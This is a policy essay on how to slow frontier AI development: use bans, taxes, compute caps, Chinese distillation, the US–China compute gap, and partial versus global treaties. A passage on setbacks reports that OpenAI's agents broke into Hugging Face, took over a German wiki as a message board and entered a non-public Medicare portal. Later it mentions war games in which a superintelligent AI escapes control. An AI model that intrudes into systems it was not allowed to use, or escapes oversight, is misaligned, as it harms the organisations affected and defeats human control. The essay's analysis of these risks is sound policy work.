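Investors care more about future sales than present ones. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates and finds that companies need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify what they are spending. That is five or six times what they earn now. An investor counting on such growth might ignore a ban that cuts today's sales by 1%, unless she expected more bans to follow.

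Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on data centers with revenue. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) suggests Anthropic's slower growth and rising interest rates as likely reasons. Companies like CoreWeave have borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centers, so disappointing sales can quickly make it harder to finance new ones.

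OpenAI had less trouble raising money. By early November it had secured the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), but investors may not have known about the shortfall at the time. If OpenAI keeps buying compute as planned in 2027, that will be some evidence that even losing a fifth of its expected sales to a use restriction wouldn't slow it soon.

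### Bans, reserved professions and boycotts

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Together they affect about a million children. If each child would otherwise have brought AI companies $100 a year, a generous estimate since many use free versions, the bans cost the companies $100 million a year, or 0.1% of Todd's $100 billion. Extending the bans to all of the roughly 50 million American public school students would raise that to 5% at the same rate.

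Other rules reserve certain work for people. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, but therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. Laws against practicing medicine or law without a license also restrict what an AI company can sell directly to patients and clients. A lawyer can still use AI to draft a contract if she takes responsibility for it, so the company may sell to her instead of her client. To remove much revenue, a rule would have to stop professionals from using AI too.

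OpenAI and Anthropic depend on different customers. PitchBook (2026) attributes 80% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses, and InterCapital about 85%, while OpenAI earns most of its revenue from consumers. A ban on chatbots for teenagers would therefore affect OpenAI more, and limits on AI in offices would affect Anthropic more. Neither would affect Google much, because it can pay for AI research with advertising revenue.

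Governments can also refuse to buy from AI companies. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, and by Blodget's figures the company's total revenue still rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

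A boycott of one company mostly helps its competitors, so boycotters would have to give up AI altogether to slow the frontier. Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's political and military ties, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.5% of its revenue.

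Greenblatt's formula for research speed can convert these losses into delays. The table assumes that every frontier company immediately cuts its research compute by the same percentage as its revenue falls, and that the capability would otherwise arrive in 12 months.

| Revenue lost | Delay if people do all the research | Delay if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the two school bans) | 4 hours | 9 hours |
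| 5% (a ban in all American public schools) | 9 days | 19 days |
| 20% | 1.3 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 12 months |

The real delays would be shorter, because cash and existing contracts would postpone most of the cuts until after the 12 months. Only a restriction on using AI for ordinary office work and programming could plausibly remove 20% or more of the companies' revenue, and no government has come close to imposing one.

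### The 2022 debate about deployment

People interested in AI safety were debating whether restricting the use of AI would slow its development before AI companies earned much. In the comments under Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing down AI, one reader argued that limiting the release of AI systems would slow improvement in the most capable models by reducing funding. Another reader disagreed for three reasons.

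One was that AI progress depended on cheaper compute, which came mainly from general progress in chipmaking and from demand in markets such as video games and speech recognition. The most powerful models contributed little to that demand. This is much less true now. Data centers brought in nearly nine tenths of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. But frontier companies still account for only part of the demand for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

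The second reason was that spending on researchers and compute depended only loosely on deploying the strongest models. DeepMind, for instance, was useful to Google for things like speech synthesis, and Google might have been treating it as a long-term investment. That still describes Google fairly well, but OpenAI and Anthropic now depend on selling access to their best models, a change the commenter had said was possible.

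The last point was that a company could show restraint by releasing a model more carefully instead of withholding it. In 2022, a shortage of good ideas and people held safety back more than haste did. Companies can still make releases safer without giving up many sales. This could reduce the harm from released models, but it wouldn't slow the next ones because the revenue that funds training would continue.

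### What happens to the unused chips

The biggest problem with restricting use is that a company that loses customers can use the freed chips for research. The restriction would then speed up frontier AI until the loss of revenue reduced what the company could spend on training.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers in 2025. Suppose a company with that split loses half its customers and moves the chips that served them to research. Its research compute rises by a third, and by Greenblatt's formula its progress speeds up by 14%. Suppose the money then runs short after a year, leaving the company with half the research compute it would otherwise have had. From then on, its progress falls to 73% of its normal speed.

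| When the capability would otherwise arrive | Effect of losing half the customers |
|---|---|
| In 12 months | 1.4 months earlier |
| In 18 months | Almost none |
| In 24 months | 2.2 months later |
| In 36 months | 6.5 months later |

If AI did all the research, both the early speedup and the later slowdown would be larger. If dangerous AI is less than 18 months away, a severe use restriction on its own could therefore bring it closer.

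A company might not respond this way. It could instead serve other customers who were waiting for compute, or lower its prices to attract new ones. It could also save money by ending its expensive short-term rentals. But broad restrictions would free chips at companies that do no frontier research, and frontier developers could rent those chips more cheaply. Since the leading developers probably use less than half the world's AI compute, those chips could matter more than the ones they already have.

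Restrictions on use also leave a company free to use its models internally. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as describing a business plan built around recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue this. A company with that plan would give up customers before it stopped using AI to automate its research.

Requiring a company to devote a minimum share of its compute to customers has the opposite effect, because it takes chips away from research at once and lets the company keep earning. If a government set such a minimum first, a limit on use would become much more powerful. If a company had to devote at least 70% of the compute it used to outside customers and then lost half of those customers, it would have to halve its research too. It could avoid this by cutting prices until new customers used the spare chips, but then it would earn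 less from each chip.

### A tax on deployment

A tax would reduce the use of AI without banning any particular use. The simplest version is a token tax, a charge on the text a model processes (a token is a word or part of a word). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study such taxes mainly as a way to protect public revenue and living standards from automation. They would collect the tax at the point of sale, based on where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers abroad.

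One group of supporters also hopes to delay job losses and other disruption by making computing more expensive, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, which opposes taxing compute. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". briancalbrecht quotes him in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* and agrees that a tax would slow automation, but thinks it would be bad policy.

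A tax at a constant rate mostly causes a one-time setback to revenue. If sales would otherwise triple every year, a tax that halved them would put a company about seven and a half months behind, and sales could then grow as fast as before. The rate would have to keep rising to slow growth for longer.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability. It argues against a flat token tax because that would discourage useful, low-risk AI as much as the most powerful models. Suppose a job costs $100 with a frontier model and $60 with an older one. A 100% tax on only the frontier model would raise the cost of using it to $200. Many customers would then choose the older model, and the frontier model's developer would have less reason to train an even better one.

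A tax also partly answers the objection that restricting AI deprives the public of its benefits. People could go on using older models untaxed, and a hospital that needed the best model could pay for it, whereas a ban would stop both. The government could also spend the revenue on people who lost their jobs, at a time when it might be collecting less tax from wages. Medical research that depended on frontier models would still become more expensive unless the government exempted it.

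The essay tentatively proposes the tax as a way to slow job losses, not frontier research. The rate would depend on capability only if economic data showed that stronger models were replacing more workers. If job losses depended instead on how much people used AI of any kind, a flat tax would be better, and if AI wasn't replacing workers, neither tax would be needed. Capability is also hard to measure for tax purposes. If the tax rose too high, customers would switch to models with published weights, which they can run on their own computers.

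A tax on sales would make research look relatively more profitable, so the essay's separate limits on research compute would be needed to keep companies from moving chips to research. A government could also tax the tokens that a company's own AI researchers use. For a company that had automated most of its research, this would be close to a tax on research compute.

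## Whether restraint in one place moves development elsewhere

A tax or cap applies only to the developers a government can reach. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, a dangerous capability may appear in China instead.

### When the second developer sets the date

A dangerous capability arrives when the first developer anywhere reaches it. Suppose an American company is 12 months away from one and its Chinese rival is 18 months away. If the American company stops for good and the rival carries on as before, the capability arrives six months later than it would have. A stricter American ban can't add to this delay, because the American company has already stopped.

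But if the rival has been copying the leader, it may slow down once it has nothing new to copy. At 75% of its normal speed, its 18 months of work would take 24, so the delay would be 12 months instead of six.

In general, suppose the leader is T_L months away and the rival T_R, and they work at fractions s_L and s_R of their normal speeds. Then

delay = min(T_L/s_L, T_R/s_R) − T_L.

The table uses the same two companies and assumes that the leader stops completely.

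| Rival's speed after the leader stops | Capability arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 125% (it gains staff and investors) | Month 14.4 | 2.4 months |
| 100% | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 90% | Month 20 | 8 months |
| 75% | Month 24 | 12 months |
| 50% | Month 36 | 24 months |

The rival might not slow down at once, because it could keep copying the leader's existing models until it caught up. If it worked at full speed for those six months and at 75% afterwards, it would finish in month 22, a delay of 10 months.

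Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need a year to close a gap of four to eight months. This implies that once American companies stopped, China would work at between a third and two thirds of its normal speed.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces with its own chips, researchers and data, and those it gets from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments (simulated tasks on which models practice) and the use of American models as research assistants. An American slowdown would reduce only some of these. Smugglers would still have chips to sell, and Chinese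 programmers could still use any American model already on the market.

### How much Chinese developers gain from distillation

A Chinese developer that distills an American model sends it questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation attracts companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

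In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), says the companies sent millions of requests to American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around rules that block users in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development.

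One accusation suggests that distillation can work very quickly. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks by then, because Anthropic had switched it off for much of June.

The advisory gets some dates wrong, however. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that.

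Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials who met their American counterparts in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer that relies on it still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

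The dispute matters because the value of an American pause depends on how much losing American models would slow Chinese developers. In the example, stopping the leader delays the capability by eight months if the Chinese company slows by only 10%, and by two years if its speed is halved. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the slowdown.

American companies can also make distillation harder without slowing their own research. The three agencies recommend that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves special attention partly because companies can do something about it. If these defenses worked, China would fall further behind before any pause began, and the US government could see how long it could pause without losing its lead, instead of guessing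 how much China would slow down later.

A research cap could make distillation easier, because moving chips to customers makes American models cheaper to use, including for distillers.

### Published weights, theft and people who move

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and any developer that is behind can build on them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If the American government restrained its own companies now, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could still use it and train it further.

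Theft of an unreleased model can undermine a pause even more. Suppose the American company in the example stops, and its rival steals its best model the same day. The rival is now also 12 months from the capability, so the pause gains nothing if the rival works at full speed, and four months if it works at 75% of its normal speed. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and says that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a government. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because companies need time to improve their security. Any company that plans a long pause should probably secure its models first.

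Algorithms are easier to take than weights because a researcher can remember them. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, telling a trailing developer about the leader's last six months of discoveries is equivalent to giving it 1.7 times as much compute. Published papers can also spread such discoveries, so the August proposal to make companies publish their safety research and most of the code would help Chinese developers wherever that work also improved capabilities.

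Whole companies could move too, but they would struggle to find enough chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Other countries share the remaining 18%, some of which American companies already use. In many countries, a frontier company that left would also need American licenses to buy more chips. Its home government might still be able to interfere, as Beijing did after the developer Manus moved to Singapore.

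Climate policy offers some evidence on how often companies move to escape regulation. Economists call it "carbon leakage" when one country's restrictions raise emissions abroad. Studies of the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little of it, though the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. Factories and data centers are expensive to move, but researchers and algorithms are not. More importantly, if a tenth of the avoided emissions reappear abroad, a climate policy still keeps nine tenths of its benefit. With AI, one successful developer abroad is enough to end the delay, even if every other company stays and complies.

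### How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates of the gap range from about three to ten months. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough measure of China's position, although a Chinese company might have a better model that it hasn't released.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

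The lag depends on the date of the comparison. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access on October 23, so the lag at launch was 52 days. The lag grows by a day for each day that passes without a better open-weight model. Willison also quotes another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, which ranked K3.1 Pro second at launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5.

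The gap is wider on cybersecurity. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was about level with the best closed models of March and April. Epoch AI made this comparison before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on narrow hacking tasks but seven months behind on longer exercises. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap when the questions are secret. A likely explanation is that developers train their models for the public tests.

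| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on a general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on narrow and longer cybersecurity tasks | 4 and 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
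| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Automating AI research involves long tasks unlike those in any public test, so the larger figures are probably a better guide to who would automate it first.

The gap that matters for a pause is the one between companies' best models, including unreleased ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The true gap is roughly the public gap plus the time American companies hold a model before releasing it, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the public gap is three months, an American company holds its model for three months and a Chinese company holds its model for one, the true gap is five months. Outsiders rarely know these holding times. OpenAI canceled a release in September over safety concerns, so at least one American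 model from that period is missing from public comparisons.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack argued in October that these months matter less than the American advantage in compute, which he puts at nine to one. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, or about 6.4 to one. Bogaart and colleagues report newer shares that come to about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says ten to one.

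Each country divides its chips among several companies, so one company's advantage over a foreign rival is smaller than the advantage of one country over the other. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Greenblatt's formula gives 1.8 times if people do all the research and 3.5 times if AI does it all, so 1.9 is a cautious estimate for companies that already automate much of their work.

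Such a company could give up most of its research compute and still keep pace. If both companies now spend 66% of their compute on research, the American one could cut its share to about 19% before its research compute fell below its rival's. That is close to the 20% in Dean and Larsen's example of a research cap. At 15%, the American company would progress somewhat more slowly than the Chinese one, and its lead would gradually shrink.

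Parrack also thinks American companies may lose little time by slowing down, because doing so could spare them setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

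This record comes from one company, and nobody knows how many of the accidents a slower pace would have prevented. Avoiding a few weeks or months of setbacks might make up for a 60-day waiting period, but not for a cap that delays development by a year. If avoiding accidents did make up for all the lost time, slowing down would not delay dangerous capabilities. Parrack's argument should therefore reassure officials who worry about China, but people who want more time before superintelligence would get only fewer accidents, which they would welcome, and no extra time.

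Parrack adds that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. It could use them as workers or to defend against cyberattacks. This would help against a hostile government, but less against a misaligned model if the defenders were copies of that same model.

### Pooled chips, failed controls and a lost lead

Parrack considers three ways the compute advantage might fail. One is that China could combine its companies' chips while American companies kept competing with each other. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute implies that OpenAI has only 1 to 1.5 times as much as all of China. If OpenAI spent 15% of its compute on research and a combined Chinese project spent 66%, the Chinese project would have roughly three to four times as much research compute as OpenAI.

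China would find this difficult because its companies use different kinds of chips, compete with one another and have customers to serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them. A government in a hurry could still divert chips from serving customers. The United States could respond by raising the cap or letting its own companies work together, if it noticed in time.

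Export controls might also fail. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies use loopholes in the controls to reach the frontier. Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, independently reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. AI Futures Project, however, expects in *Why America Wins* that China's own chipmaking will remain behind through 2027 and 2028.

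If China's supply of compute doubled, the leading American company would have about 1.75 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, down from 3.5 times. It could then cut the share of its compute spent on research only to about 38% before falling behind in research compute. A 15% cap on that share would leave it with less than half of its Chinese counterpart's research compute.

The last possibility is that the United States slows down too much by accident and China pulls ahead. If American research could run 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But that speed advantage depends on both countries having equally good models. A Chinese company with a better model would have better automated researchers, which would offset some of its shortage of chips. American officials might not know that the United States had fallen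 behind until the company released the model, and the dangerous capability could arrive before the United States caught up.

### Whether careless developers gain

Restraint can change who reaches a capability first as well as when. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with a new model, and a careless one 30%. If the careful company stops and the careless one builds the model six months later, the world is safer only if people use those six months to bring the careless company's risk below 10%.

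Restraint lets less careful companies get ahead mainly when it is voluntary, since the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to promise it. A law that slows all American companies equally doesn't help a careless American company overtake a careful one, though it may still help a careless foreign company. The danger is greater with a long pause than with one as short as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

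Development moving abroad can make later restraint harder even if the foreign companies aren't reckless. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone when the government objected to it, but Moonshot can't do that with a model whose weights people have already downloaded. If the lead passed to companies that publish their weights, a government that discovered a dangerous ability after release couldn't withdraw the model.

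However, a careful company that races to stay ahead also helps careless ones, because they can distill its models and copy its methods. If it slows down, they have less to copy. In the example, if the rival depends heavily on copying, stopping the careful leader gains a year or two, which might be enough to make even a less careful rival safer. If the rival barely depends on the leader, stopping gains only about six months and gives up the leader's influence over how the first dangerous model is built and used.

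## Whether partial measures lead to a global halt or replace it

No country can gain many years of delay by itself, because other countries can keep developing frontier AI. For people who want that much time, a partial measure's most important effect may be on the chance of an agreement that binds everyone.

### What a change in that chance is worth

Suppose a partial measure delays dangerous AI by *d* years and a global agreement would delay it by *D* years. The chance of an agreement is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it. If the delays add up, the measure increases the expected total as long as

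d > (p₀ − p₁) × D.

A research cap that gains one year is therefore worth having unless it lowers the chance of a ten-year agreement by more than ten percentage points. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues put the chance of the agreement they want, or something like it, at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the chance is 5%, the cap is worth having even if it rules the agreement out. If it is 20%, the cap would have to cut the chance by more than half to outweigh the year it gains.

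A measure that gains less time can do net harm even if it lowers the chance of a global halt only slightly. A waiting period that gains two months does net harm if it lowers the chance of the ten-year agreement by more than 1.7 percentage points. Someone who hopes for a thirty-year halt should also be more cautious, since even the one-year cap does net harm if it lowers the chance of that halt by more than about three points.

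### How a partial measure could help

Rivals will sign an agreement only if they can check each other's compliance, and a national rule gives companies and governments a reason to develop the tools to do so. Dean and Larsen expect later regulation to be faster to write and more workable if companies have already built and tested a system for disclosing their compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the equipment for monitoring data centers under an American-Chinese deal would take one or two years to prepare. A cap that delayed frontier AI by a year could provide much of that time.

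National rules can also show good faith. Kokotajlo's team originally described a future in which regulation begins with a deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because many Americans want regulation whatever other countries do.

Once a rule exists, some people and companies have a reason to extend it. Inspectors and makers of monitoring equipment would have more work under an international agreement, and companies subject to a cap would want their foreign competitors capped too.

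Governments may also need existing measures to build on when opinion changes suddenly. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and AI companies. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agree to a global shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. These outcomes reflect only what the players imagined, but two governments that already had inspectors and a list of data centers could act sooner. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the two countries may soon have at least a small channel.

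### How it could get in the way

A weak law lets politicians claim that they have dealt with the problem. Leicht, who opposes a pause, sees a similar effect as an advantage. He thinks modest slowing could protect the industry from a much harsher crackdown by giving defenders and institutions time to adapt. Someone who wants a halt could accept his prediction and treat it as a reason to oppose modest slowing.

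Leicht distinguishes three kinds of slowing, which he would combine in sequence. Input limits cap resources such as research compute, safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time. Input limits are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to customers, and Sacks has made a similar argument for putting compute into products. But Leicht thinks companies could game input limits fairly easily.

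Leicht expects Congress or the White House to try to slow AI soon, with or without a Chinese deal. If nobody has prepared a good method, he thinks they will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two or reserving all compute for customers. Lifland and colleagues recommend reserving compute for customers as a first step, so a lack of preparation might lead to a stronger measure than Leicht's plan would.

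Partial measures also use up political influence. Legislators who have just fought over one AI law may not want to take up another, and companies can use the first law to block later ones. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have blocked some state powers. Voluntary schemes may also lead the public to stop asking for more, if people mistake them for real control. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which the outside monitoring Amodei proposed for his own company lacked.

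Measures aimed at China can directly damage negotiations. Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. He worries more about smuggling than about Chinese resentment, because if Beijing doesn't know where smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it has no secret project, even if it sincerely wants a deal. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

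### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project would pause American AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. Its preferred deal, Plan A, was published in July 2026 as a scenario that runs to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central idea as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with other major powers joining.

Under Plan A, both countries forbid rapid recursive self-improvement. Companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centers, but keep customers' conversations private. Several companies in several countries reach the frontier together. The two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level then work on alignment in closely guarded data centers, and superintelligence arrives around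 2040 if the work succeeds.

To make this enforceable, the two countries would jointly control sales of new chips and move existing ones to sites that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The plan is also meant to limit catch-up if the deal collapses. After several years, both countries could race with ten or a hundred times the compute they had when they signed. Under the plan, each would put its new data centers where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Even with Plan A in force, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

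Plan B applies if negotiations fail and China's government seems determined to race regardless. Lifland proposes that American companies then resume as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the United States tries to slow China down.

The two plans are hard to pursue separately. Many of the steps that would slow China, such as tighter export controls, could also spoil the talks, and the United States has already taken some of them. China could also negotiate slowly while it caught up. If catching up took a year, American negotiators would have about a year before they had to choose Plan B.

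### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI wants progress towards superintelligence to stop until people can build it safely, which may take decades. It proposes an agreement that the United States and China would lead through an executive council while pressing other countries to join. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

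MIRI has an objection to each cheaper option:

- **An American pause** might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.
- **A five-year halt** might reduce the risk a lot, but could still be too short. Leaders can end a long agreement early if alignment turns out to be easy.
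- **A limit on compute alone** would let algorithms improve, sometimes in jumps. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.
- **Licensing** assumes that regulators can recognize a safe superintelligence, and MIRI says nobody knows how to align one.
- **Automated alignment research** relies on AIs that may be too weak to solve the problem or too misaligned to trust with it.

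MIRI nevertheless accepts partial measures as a start. Its staged version starts with transparency and confidence-building, because governments have usually built arms control agreements that way.

The main objection to a halt of several decades is that it might collapse early. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two. MIRI concedes that its own agreement might fail too. The choice between them depends largely on whether alignment would take longer than rivals can keep to an agreement.

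### Whether slowing at home could be enough

Amodei, who rejects a halt, believes that the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He writes little about international coordination in his November essay, so Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Amodei never states this, and his three-step plan includes talks with China.

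Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. He supports a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended against criticism from Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten. If Anthropic alone stopped, that would gain at most the few months its rivals need to catch up, so the case for SURA as a step towards a global halt depends on raising awareness. A leading company that gave up its business because of the danger might convince governments, which a 14-day wait can't do. But it would also lose its power to set an example for competitors, which Amodei's strategy relies on.

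No past treaty can settle how hard alignment is, but two of them offer evidence on whether partial agreements grow.

### The Montreal Protocol grew

Governments' first agreement to protect the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention of 1985, covered only research, cooperation and monitoring, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, after scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. It began with a 50% cut in CFC production and a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021) recounts. Members later agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 1996, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

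By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and members had phased out more than 98% of their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Climate Home News attributes this success to several features of the treaty. Members could speed up the cuts or add chemicals as the science changed. Developing countries got more time to comply and financial help, starting with $160 million for the first three years. Members could also threaten trade measures against countries that broke the rules. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* adds that the treaty banned trade between members and outsiders, so a country that stayed out lost customers instead of gaining them.

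CFCs also had substitutes and no military value, which helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Its success shows that a partial treaty can grow, but not which feature was decisive.

### The 1963 test ban stayed partial

The United States once matched a unilateral Soviet halt to nuclear testing. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put the U.S. government under great political pressure. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets did, and talks on a permanent ban began on October 31. The Soviet halt of 1985 worked less well, as the United States never matched it.

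The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviets resumed testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests, including British ones, in the six years from 1953 to 1958. The yearly rate more than doubled after the pause, though the comparison is rough. A sudden end to an AI pause might similarly produce a burst of progress.

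Disagreement over inspections prevented a full ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspections because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and new American data wrongly suggested that this was even harder than experts had thought. American officials first asked for about 20 inspections a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept two or three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

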